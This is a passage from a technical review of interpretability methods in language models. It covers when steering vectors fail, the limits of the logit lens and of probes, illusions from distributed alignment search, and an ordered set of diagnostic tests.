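The profile also measures how strongly small random pushes change the output, which identifies unstable layers. The two accuracies define three regimes.

| Lens accuracy | Accuracy with the network | Billa's interpretation | Ordinary steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Not yet represented | Fails, as would any method |
| Low | High | Present but nonlinear | Fails |
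| High | High | Aligned with the output | Works |

In Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero for all five main groups of prompts up to layer 15 of 26, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The network could already continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," with 91 percent accuracy at layer 5.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built more families of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and used 24 of them. For each family, Billa measured the highest lens accuracy at any layer and the most that a steering vector raised the probability of a chosen answer. The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. As a rule of thumb, Billa expects steering to have a negligible effect when lens accuracy is below 0.05 and to be viable when it is above 0.1.

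Part of this correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. These figures come from only 9 to 14 families per model.

The lens is also most accurate on prompts that the model answers as expected. On prompts that Gemma got wrong, the lens's accuracy was between 0 and 17 percent. Some families may therefore score low because the model hasn't learned the answer or gives another word a higher probability, regardless of how it encodes the concept.

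*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the lens requires one known correct token. It therefore can't be used for behaviours such as sycophancy or corrigibility, or for free text in general. Where it can be used, it is helpful for choosing a layer. In four of the five main groups, the layer with the highest lens accuracy was the best one for steering or nearly as good.

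### The missing linear comparison

A gap between the lens and the network does not necessarily mean that the encoding is nonlinear. The lens is linear and fixed, while the network is nonlinear and trained, so either difference could produce the gap.

Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y. The concept is x, which is 1 or −1. The output matrix reads only y, which is 0 at this layer, so the lens can't detect the concept. A trained network can learn to copy x into y and score perfectly. The gap between the lens and the network is then as large as it can be, even though copying x into y is a linear operation and a linear probe could read x directly. A steering vector along x would also work if the model's later layers copy x into y.

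The gap was largest on the geography prompts, where the lens reached an accuracy of at most 0.28 in Gemma-2-2B and the network reached 1.00. Billa also tried a learned lens, which adds a trained linear map and an offset before the output matrix. At layer 22, this raised accuracy on geography from 0.26 to 0.70, closing about 59 percent of the gap if the network's accuracy at that layer was also 1.00. Billa trained the map on ordinary web text, so one trained on geography might have closed more.

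An ordinary steering vector also worked for geography. At its best layer, it raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.08 in one of Billa's analyses and by 0.24 in another. The original lens peaked at the final layer, where the vector had almost no effect, while the learned lens correctly indicated layer 22. For the other four groups, the original lens indicated better layers than the learned lens did.

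The network's perfect score is suspicious because Gemma itself gave the expected answer to only 60 percent of the geography prompts. The network must have added something it learned in training, perhaps just which answers the prompts called for. Billa's comparison has no control with shuffled answers to check for this. *Steerable but Not Decodable* includes one, for a task in which six models had to name an object's colour. Networks trained on the correct answers had the right colour among their top ten tokens in 82 to 88 percent of cases, but networks trained on shuffled answers scored 88 to 99 percent. The first group could therefore have succeeded just by learning which colours were common.

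Billa's results for trained linear probes are inconclusive. The probes exceeded 93 percent accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Billa argues that a probe can separate almost any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. That is true for the examples a probe is trained on, but Billa cross-validated these probes, and a probe trained on an arbitrary grouping should score near chance on new examples.

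Unequal groups may be a better explanation. To build the steering vectors, Billa compared prompts that had one chosen answer with all the others. In the sequence group, only 10 of 433 prompts had the chosen answer, "November", so always guessing "other" would be right 97.7 percent of the time. For geography, it would be right 90 percent of the time. The probes' 93 percent accuracy doesn't support Billa's classification of some layers as nonlinear. If the probes sorted the same groups, as Billa's explanation suggests, that accuracy is little evidence of what the activations contain. If the probes really could read the concepts, then the concepts were linearly readable at those layers.

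A fair comparison would require training a linear map and a nonlinear network on the same prompts, with the same output tokens, and scoring both on new items. The network's score would be evidence of nonlinear encoding only if it were higher than the linear map's.

Liu applied Billa's framework to overthinking, replacing the network with a linear probe. The probe scored 81.5 percent and the lens-like measure 58.6 percent, and Liu concluded that the signal was present but not aligned with the output. This gap can't show that the encoding is nonlinear, because the linear probe got the higher score.

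The two figures also seem to describe different tasks. Liu defines the 58.6 percent as separating overthinking from other mistakes, but the 81.5 percent comes from separating overthinking from correct answers. On the first task, the linear probe scored 71.6 percent, or 62.3 percent with both groups weighted equally, so much of the gap between the two figures may come from the difference in task.

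### Steering without alignment

Steering can work even when lens accuracy is low. *Steerable but Not Decodable* built vectors for whole tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by subtracting the mean activation for prompts without examples from the mean for prompts with examples. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave the right capital 88 percent of the time. But the lens's top ten tokens included the right capital for at most 5.6 percent of the prompts at any layer.

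The ten cases of this kind mentioned in the first section came from 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. There were only three combinations in which the lens succeeded and steering failed. Steering usually worked best in early layers, while the lens began to work only in late ones.

This result seems opposite to Billa's because the vectors served different purposes. Billa's vectors pushed the model towards a particular answer. Near the end of the network, adding such a vector d changes the token scores by roughly W · d, where W is the output matrix, so the vector's alignment with W matters a great deal. A vector that makes the model name the capital has to be added early enough for later layers to find the answer, and it doesn't need to align with the output direction for any capital's name. In the paper, passing successful task vectors through the output matrix gave fragments such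 as "deo" and "aber" as the top tokens.

Liu found similarly meaningless tokens for the overthinking direction and took them as a further sign that steering couldn't move it. But vectors that steer with over 90 percent accuracy also produce such tokens, so the tokens can't explain the failure.

### When the best probe is a poor steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker explain why the direction that reads a concept best may change it poorly. Suppose one entry of the activation is x = c + n, where c is the sentiment of a text and n depends on its topic, and another entry is y = n. The best probe computes x − y, which cancels n and leaves c, so its direction is (1, −1). If sentiment and topic are unrelated, the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative texts points along (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction would raise x as intended but also lower y, which changes the topic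 signal.

They studied a family of directions that runs from one extreme to the other,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ describes how activations vary within each group and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as a good probe does. A very large λ gives the difference of means.

At each point along this range, the researchers measured how well the direction read the concept and how well it steered, using steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means, while for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

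Someone who steers with probe weights may therefore see a weak effect and wrongly attribute it to how the model encodes the concept. The use of probe weights can't explain Liu's null result, since Liu also tried differences of means.

*Stories in Space* (2026) added probe weights at a single layer, chosen because probes worked well there, and found no effect on the output. The probe's reading of the concept changed at that layer but returned to normal within a few layers, apparently because of self-repair. When the researchers steered at a range of layers, the change lasted to the output.

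### Choosing the layer and the strength

The best layer for reading a concept is often not the best one for steering it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared three models that process text, images and sound. The best layer for probes was from 29 to 100 percent of the way through the network, while the best for steering was always between 48 and 74 percent. In speech recognition models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared each layer's probe accuracy with the benefit of steering there, and found almost no correlation in one case but a correlation of 0.64 in another.

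Hundia and colleagues measured how much the choice of layer affects steering for five behaviours in three models, using 22 layers and five steering strengths. As a shortcut, they tried steering at the layer with the largest d′, the measure of separation Braun used to compare datasets. On multiple-choice questions, that layer gave a median of 83 percent of the best possible improvement, and trying the three layers with the largest d′ gave 97 percent.

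The exceptions show that a poor choice of layer can easily make a working method look weak. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the unsteered model chose the target answer 36 percent of the time. Steering at the layer with the largest d′ raised this to 48 percent, while steering at the best layer raised it to 80 percent. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, but the difference is too large to be noise.

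Too much strength can also hide an effect. If steering adds αm to the score of a token, its probability p changes at the rate

dp/dα = p(m − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to the tokens with the largest m, so m̄ rises. A token gains only until m̄ overtakes its own m, and then it declines.

For example, suppose "glad" has a probability of 10 percent and m = 2, and "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.1 percent and m = 4. Suppose also that steering leaves the scores of all other tokens unchanged. At α = 2, the probability of "glad" rises to 58 percent. At α = 4, it falls to 3 percent, and "ecstatic" has 97 percent. An experimenter who counted only "glad" and tested only α = 4 would conclude that the vector had the wrong effect.

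Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that in a simplified language model, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as steering strength increases. They saw the same pattern in real models. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar curve for whole answers. The target trait became more pronounced at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence fell throughout.

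### Examples that differ in the wrong way

A steering vector can also fail because the examples used to build it differ in more than the concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created this problem for ten concepts from AxBench. They built two sets of examples of the same size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single group of topics. For each set, they subtracted the average over all concepts from the target concept's mean.

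With the skewed examples, the vector pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine of 0.85. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they removed the topic's direction u from the vector v,

v − u(u · v)

the score recovered to 0.583. The model and its encoding of the concepts were the same throughout, so the examples alone had cost the vector nearly half its effect.

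This repair works only if the experimenter knows what went wrong and has labels for it. Xenos and colleagues also tried a method that needs no topic labels and keeps the directions along which activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts. It reached 0.543 on the skewed examples.

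## Does a more flexible intervention that works prove a nonlinear encoding?

When a steering vector fails, it is natural to try a more flexible intervention, such as a trained subspace, a curved path or a small neural network that edits each activation. Liu's editing network, for example, raised accuracy on the medical questions by 2.8 points, where fixed vectors had produced no reliable gain. This doesn't prove that the model encodes its mistakes nonlinearly, because a trained intervention may have learned something the model never contained, or it may push the model along a path it doesn't normally use.

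*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to locate concepts inside language models. In the part about causal variables, one team entered two methods that added nonlinear layers to distributed alignment search (DAS). The organisers scored them by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches that produce the predicted output. We can't tell from this score whether the extra layers found a nonlinear code or did some of the computing themselves.

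### Any network can match any algorithm

DAS rotates the axes of an activation h and patches some of the new coordinates. One can replace the rotation with any invertible function φ. The intervention then computes φ(h), replaces some of its coordinates with those from another run, and applies φ⁻¹ to the result.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without any limit on φ. Under five assumptions, some φ aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task:

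1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with strings of text.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activation, at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

φ can act as a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, V. Each activation belongs to exactly one input, so φ can give it two coordinates, the value of V for that input and a code for the input itself. Now suppose we patch in V from another run. If the new value equals the old one, nothing changes, and the network's answer is right because it solves the task. If the value differs, the two coordinates form a combination that no real input produces. φ⁻¹ can send this combination to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the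 answer the algorithm predicts. The intervention then works because φ computes V, whether or not the network does.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the output matrix may prevent some tokens from ever ranking first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

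### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps.

They began with a small three-layer network that compared two pairs of vectors and judged whether both pairs matched or both differed. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two of the three algorithms they tested, which seemed to show where the network keeps the result of each comparison. With a nonlinear map, IIA for those two algorithms was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also exceeded 80 percent on a copy of the network with random weights. The third algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every map, probably because even the nonlinear one was too small, so flexible maps don't always succeed.

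The team then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Models with random weights can't do this task at all, but nonlinear maps still reached an IIA of 100 percent on them at every size.

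The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after training, and the maps scored lower on them than they had before training. A high IIA from a flexible map can therefore be very weak evidence of what a network has learned.

The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect both before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers became nearly perfect only later in training, and the performance of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own.

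The scores come from new sentences, so these maps hadn't simply memorised the ones they were trained on. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data.

### How flexible should the map be?

Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that the encoding is linear, which is what they want to test, but if they allow any map, they can find any variable in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility between these extremes.

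One reply is to prefer the simplest map that works. In the largest Pythia model, the linear maps succeeded roughly when the model did, which makes a linear encoding seem more plausible than one that takes eight layers to find. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about complexity years earlier and never settled it.

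Another reply is to derive the map from a proposed mechanism, as in the magnitude intervention on small recurrent networks. Such a map is nonlinear, but it has few ways to work by accident.

One could also take linear codes as the default. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. As with onion representations, the lack of known examples is only weak evidence.

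Sutter and colleagues also stress generalisation to unseen cases. The failure on new names makes this the most useful of the replies, because testing on unseen cases distinguishes a map that captures a general variable from one that has memorised a list.

### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Restricting the map to a single direction doesn't solve the problem either. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why patching along a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though the whole-state patch copies everything at the site.

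Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w be the direction in which a small change most affects the answer. To first order (for changes small enough that the network responds in proportion), whole-state patching has the effect w·Δ. Patching only along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

(w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the activation into orthogonal parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts shift the answer in the opposite direction.

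Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The inputs differ only in the first, with Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends on both, with w = (1, 1). The direction halfway between Δ and w is d = (0.924, 0.383).

| What is copied | Change in the activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Part along d | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

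The part along d moves the activation by 0.354 in the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ. Copying the rest would undo this move. The extra 0.207 comes from leaving the rest out, so it doesn't mean that d isolates the concept better.

The largest possible ratio depends on the angle θ between Δ and w:

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45° this gives 1.207, as in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the last layer of real models for tasks with two possible answers, which allows a ratio of about 3.3.

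Whether a method reaches the maximum depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way at the last layer and position had 2.98 times the effect of copying the whole state. That site is a complete cut, so copying the whole state there has exactly the same effect as changing the input. The review itself therefore can't produce the excess effect.

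The team then changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of changing the input rather than producing ever larger effects. Across fourteen models, the effects of the learned directions were a median of 3 percent away from that target. This closeness is expected, because the objective rewarded it. The same site in the same model gave effects of different sizes under the two objectives, so the size of a learned effect is a poor measure of how strongly the site carries a concept.

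In the middle of the network, the excess can be much larger relative to the effect of whole-state patching. At the review's verb in layer 10, whole-state patching had 9 percent of the effect of changing the input, and DAS had 86 percent. When the team held all later attention weights at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 9 percent. The learned direction had worked mostly by making later positions attend more to the verb.

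Across six small models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the answer even though whole-state patching had no significant effect, alone or combined with another part of the same layer. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 percent of the full effect. Training DAS to produce the full effect didn't prevent the excess here, because most single sites produce only a fraction of that effect. The excess largely disappeared when the team measured each site's own whole-state effect and trained DAS to match it.

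### Dormant pathways

In the two-coordinate example, now suppose w = (0, 1), so the output does not depend on the first coordinate. Patching the whole state has no effect, because the inputs differ only in that coordinate. Patching along the diagonal between the two coordinates still has an effect of 0.5.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between the inputs but don't affect the output, with a dormant direction, along which activations could affect the output but don't differ between the inputs. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one, which then affects the output.

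Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. If we run it on 1 and on 5, then patch the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the second run's output exactly, even though the patch did not change the third value, the only one that normally carries x to the output.

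Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out who received a gift. They trained DAS directions for the order of the names in the feedforward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found contributes little to this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 percent means no preference remained on average.

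| What they patched | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feedforward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Copying the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the three interventions gave similar results, and further checks supported the learned direction. But intervening on this direction also had a larger effect than copying the whole state, so a direction can have an inflated effect without being illusory.

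The first column could also mean that the block really does represent the order of the names, but twice, with opposite effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible because it would have to happen in most feedforward blocks that lie between two components exchanging a signal. Their best evidence is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

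Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that real activations vary in directions that don't affect the output, so a good direction may have a disconnected part. In the toy network, they removed that part from the direction of the third value, the one that carries x. Only 20 percent of the direction's effect remained, so the test would reject the correct direction.

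By the same arithmetic, the illusory diagonal keeps 40 percent of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If we rescale what remains of each direction to length 1, both keep their full effect. The toy network therefore gives no reason to trust the test. Makelov and colleagues say that the network's labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden values makes the two directions swap roles.

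Wu and colleagues also object that the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of trials. By that measure, DAS had found no effect that could mislead researchers. This objection is fair for the name task but applies less to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues patched directions in GPT-2 XL's feedforward blocks and did change its answers about facts, for instance moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The effect again vanished without the disconnected part, and copying the whole block did almost nothing.

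The two groups disagree about what a successful patch means, but neither disputes the −8 percent result. That result is reliable evidence about whether a block passes on the order of the names, because patching the whole state would have copied the signal however it was encoded.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also connect two unrelated concepts. In its hypothetical example, a neuron added to a language model records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no influence on anything. A direction elsewhere in the same layer determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A map that joins the two makes the model appear to choose the verb by gender.

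Suppose each signal is either 1 or −1. Copying the gender signal along the diagonal moves the verb signal from −1 to 0, only halfway to 1. A rotation can move it no further when both signals are equally large. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the axes, which lets it move the verb signal all the way to 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows this wider class of maps in its version of DAS.

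In Makelov and colleagues' case, the direction that changes the output is normally dormant. Here the model constantly uses it for another purpose, so checking for dormant directions wouldn't reveal the problem. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS with linear maps found such features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

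### Different vectors, the same behaviour

Ordinary steering vectors have a related problem, since quite different vectors may produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that a small steering vector changes the token scores by

αJv

where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and behaviour can't show which of them represents the concept. J differs from prompt to prompt, however, so v₀ would have to make no difference on all of them.

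They tested this on five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores of the generated text by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. Difference-of-means vectors and vectors along the main direction of variation had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

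This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the random vectors had a length of 1, which may be tiny next to the steering vector. In a separate test with random vectors of matched length, adding one changed the token scores 54 to 105 percent as much as steering had. Those directions clearly affected the model's output, even if the trait classifiers detected little change. Two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions may also have given similar sentiment scores because neither changed the sentiment much.

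Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions the output ignores by counting those in which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts. But this count would also include dormant directions, where activations don't vary but pushing along them can still change the output. The mathematical point holds for any direction the output does ignore, but the number of such directions remains unknown.

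*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested more directly whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. It broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts, made with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, into the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a vector encodes its concept, the autoencoder's feature for that concept should be among the strongest. For every combination of method and layer, that feature appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, no better than chance.

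The vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most, yet they were nearly at right angles to the autoencoder features for their concepts. Some vectors computed without training seemed to match the autoencoder better, but mostly on features for formatting and syntax. These results are evidence against inferring a concept's direction from a vector that steers well. They are weaker evidence against linear encoding, because the autoencoder may have split a concept across many features or learned none that fits it well.

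The same doubt applies to interventions along curves. When Curveball steering succeeds where a fixed vector fails, other maps might have produced the same change in behaviour, so its success doesn't show what shape the encoding has.

### Controls for a claim of nonlinear encoding

The most obvious control after the Pythia result is to train the same map, with the same data and effort, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is no evidence of a learned encoding. If it fails on the random copy, that is more informative, but the map may still exploit something the trained model uses for another purpose, as in the example of gender and verbs.

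Shuffled labels, which cast doubt on the networks that seemed to read an object's colour, can also test interventions. The experimenter trains the intervention to produce arbitrary answers and subtracts the resulting score from the original one. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, includes this kind of control. Before the subtraction, DAS typically had two to three times the effect of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that after the subtraction, DAS did better on the typical task in only the two smallest of nine model sizes. For Liu's editing network, this control would show how much of the 2.8 points depends on a real difference between right and wrong answers.

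The linear method also needs equal capacity. A neural network that beats a difference of means has usually had more parameters, a better objective and access to the model's outputs. The linear map should therefore have the same training examples, the same objective and as many dimensions as it can use. As the Othello case showed, it should also be tried with more than one set of labels. Reporting results for maps of several sizes helps too, because a code that only an eight-layer map can find is less convincing than one that a single-layer map can find.

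Held-out values are a stricter test than held-out sentences. The Pythia maps worked on held-out sentences but failed on held-out values. For the days of the week, one could fit a curve without any activations for Thursday, then check whether moving an activation to the point the curve predicts for Thursday makes the model answer "Thursday". A lookup table would fail this test because it would have no entry for Thursday.

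An intervention that uses a dormant pathway can pass this test, because a push that works for every name also works for new ones. On new sentence templates for the gift task, DAS trained with cross-entropy still had a larger effect than patching the whole state in all 13 models that Tanyel and Ayvaz counted. Patching the whole state at the same site can reveal this problem, provided the two inputs differ only in the concept. If the names also differ, the patch copies the wrong names too and seems to fail even where the model uses the site.

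## Which tests separate the explanations of a failed steering vector?

When a steering vector fails, the concept may be absent at the steered site, present but unused, used in a form that no linear subspace isolates, or represented linearly but missed by the vector. No single experiment separates these explanations, but seven tests, run in order, can narrow them down. The tests that take the least work come first, because an early result often makes the later ones unnecessary.

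### 1. Show that the procedure could have found an effect

The positive control should use the same layers, positions and range of strengths as the failed test. In the medical study, the refusal control used later layers and higher strengths than most of the tests it was meant to support.

The failed result also needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out an effect that would matter. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu decided in advance to count a change in accuracy of less than 2.5 points either way as no effect. For the main vector, the 90 percent interval, which is usual for this kind of test, ran from −2.4 to +2.0 points, just inside that margin.

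The sample size needed depends on how many answers change. If steering corrects a share c of all n answers and spoils a similar share d, the standard error of the net change is about

√((c + d)/n)

In Liu's test, c and d were both about 11 percent and n was 1,273, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95 percent interval of about ±2.6 points. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 8,500 questions.

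The margin should also reflect how many answers the vector could have improved, because correcting a rarer mistake yields a smaller gain. Liu argues that if steering gained 2.5 points, the probability of 29 results near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵, but that calculation treats the overlapping tests as independent.

### 2. Look at single inputs

Large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, as they did when one vector moved some weekdays forwards and others back. When Liu reran three of the steering conditions, 38 to 56 percent of the answers changed.

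Some answers change by chance, so one test is to steer the same inputs twice with different random seeds and check whether the same answers change in the same way. Another is to replace the steering vector with a random vector of equal length. If the random vector changes as many answers, the steering vector may only have disturbed the model.

Consistent opposite shifts show that the vector changes something the model uses. This may be the concept combined with a second variable, such as whose turn it is in Othello, or an accidental pattern in the data, such as the answer letter. Splitting the inputs by the suspected variable can distinguish these cases.

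### 3. Patch the whole state

The first test is to patch a complete cut, such as all positions of one layer. This is equivalent to changing the input, so the experimenter only needs to run the model on both prompts and compare the outputs. If the behaviour is the same for both, the contrast between the prompts doesn't change it, and the vector's failure is not evidence about how the model encodes the feature.

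If the behaviour differs, the next step is to patch the site where the vector failed. If patching one position has no effect, the concept may just be elsewhere. To make this less likely, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch each position together with one other part of the sentence and measure what the position adds. This would detect two sites that have an effect only when patched together, but not three. In their six small models, patching the second part typically raised the estimate by only 0.2 percent of the full effect, so patching one position at a time rarely missed much on their mostly grammatical tasks.

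A successful patch is also ambiguous, because it copies the topic and wording along with the concept. To control for this in their study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues copied activations both between trivia questions with different confidence ratings and between questions with similar ones. Copying from a question with a different rating moved the rating towards that of the other question, and this shift was larger than the change caused by copying between questions with similar ratings. The effect was strongest at layer 26, at the line break after the answer.

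### 4. Compare linear and nonlinear probes

If whole-state patching has no effect, the concept may be absent from that site or present but unused. Probing can sometimes distinguish the two. If a probe can decode the concept on new examples, the concept is present and probably unused at that site.

If linear and nonlinear probes both fail, the concept is probably absent. Billa goes further and concludes from a trained nonlinear network's low score that no steering method could work. But the small recurrent networks that store sequences by magnitude could repeat sequences even though a general nonlinear probe could read almost none of them.

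A nonlinear probe that beats a linear one in a fair comparison suggests a missing second variable or a nonlinear code. Matching the probes by number of weights is impractical. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a linear probe has about 4,100 weights, while a network with 128 hidden units has over 500,000. Adding linear layers to the linear probe would give it more weights, but it would still be linear.

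A practical substitute is to train both probes on the same examples, tune each separately, and then retrain them with an arbitrary but fixed label for each word. If a probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, much of its score on the real labels comes from its own flexibility.

### 5. Patch a linear subspace, one size at a time

At a site where whole-state patching works, the experimenter can use distributed alignment search (DAS) to train subspaces of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more dimensions. Each subspace's effect on new inputs is then measured as a share of the whole-state effect. The share must reach 100 percent when the subspace includes every dimension, because that is the same as patching the whole state. If two dimensions are enough to reach 100 percent, the encoding is linear, and the steering vector either missed that subspace or could not give each input the change it needed.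 If the share stays low until the subspace fills most of the activation space, the search has found no small subspace that holds the concept.

The test also has to check that the subspace holds only the intended concept, since a large subspace can succeed by copying nearly everything. Csordás and colleagues designed their data to check this. In one example, a network has read "X d Y c", and the researchers patch in positions 1 and 3 from "b 4 a 1". The only correct output is "b d a c". A subspace that also carried position 2 would copy in the 4 and fail the test.

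Patching a learned subspace can produce effects that the site doesn't normally have. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". Patching a DAS direction at "very" in layer 12 of a small Qwen model had 49 percent of the effect of changing the input, while patching the whole state there had at most 4 percent. They recommend always reporting the whole-state effect beside the learned one, and not counting the difference as evidence about the site when the learned effect is larger.

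Patching along the difference of means is also worthwhile and needs no training. Across the small models, it had 88 percent of the effect of patching the whole state, summed over sites and excluding one task. If this patch works where adding the same vector fails, the direction is probably right, and the problem is more likely the strength or the use of the same shift for every input.

### 6. Try a restricted nonlinear intervention

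If patching the whole state works but patching linear subspaces fails, a nonlinear code is a serious possibility. But a flexible enough nonlinear intervention can succeed even on an untrained network, so the intervention should have few parameters and be tested on a prediction that wasn't used to fit it.

The magnitude intervention on the recurrent networks comes close to this. At width 64 it has 2,176 learned numbers, which make up 30 symbol vectors and four sets of scaling numbers. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 2,016 free angles, so the magnitude intervention's advantage over the linear one can't be due to size alone.

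The proposed code also predicts that a decoder must remove the symbols one by one. Csordás and colleagues trained two recurrent decoders on the stored vectors, and only the one that received its own previous output could read the sequences. The formula for the scales gives a value for every position, so a stricter test would fit it on the first six positions and try it on the last three.

If a restricted intervention fails, that counts only against the particular code it was built for.

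### 7. Erase the concept linearly, then nonlinearly

Erasure removes a concept to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The standard linear method, LEACE, makes the smallest linear change to the activations that stops any linear classifier from predicting the concept better than always guessing the more common label. A nonlinear probe may still detect the concept, because two groups with the same average can differ in spread or shape. If a concept is stored as the product of two signs, the group averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing.

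Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, developed a way to remove what is left. Their method assumes that natural activations lie near a curved surface, and tries to keep each edit close to it so that other information survives:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the activations.
2. For each activation x, find its nearest neighbours among unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary.
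3. Take the direction that most changes the network's prediction, and keep only the part along the neighbours' directions, giving more weight to those with more variation. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
4. Replace x with x − λ(u·x)u, choosing λ so that x moves by no more than a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.
5. Repeat for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eight rounds, because removing one signal can expose another.

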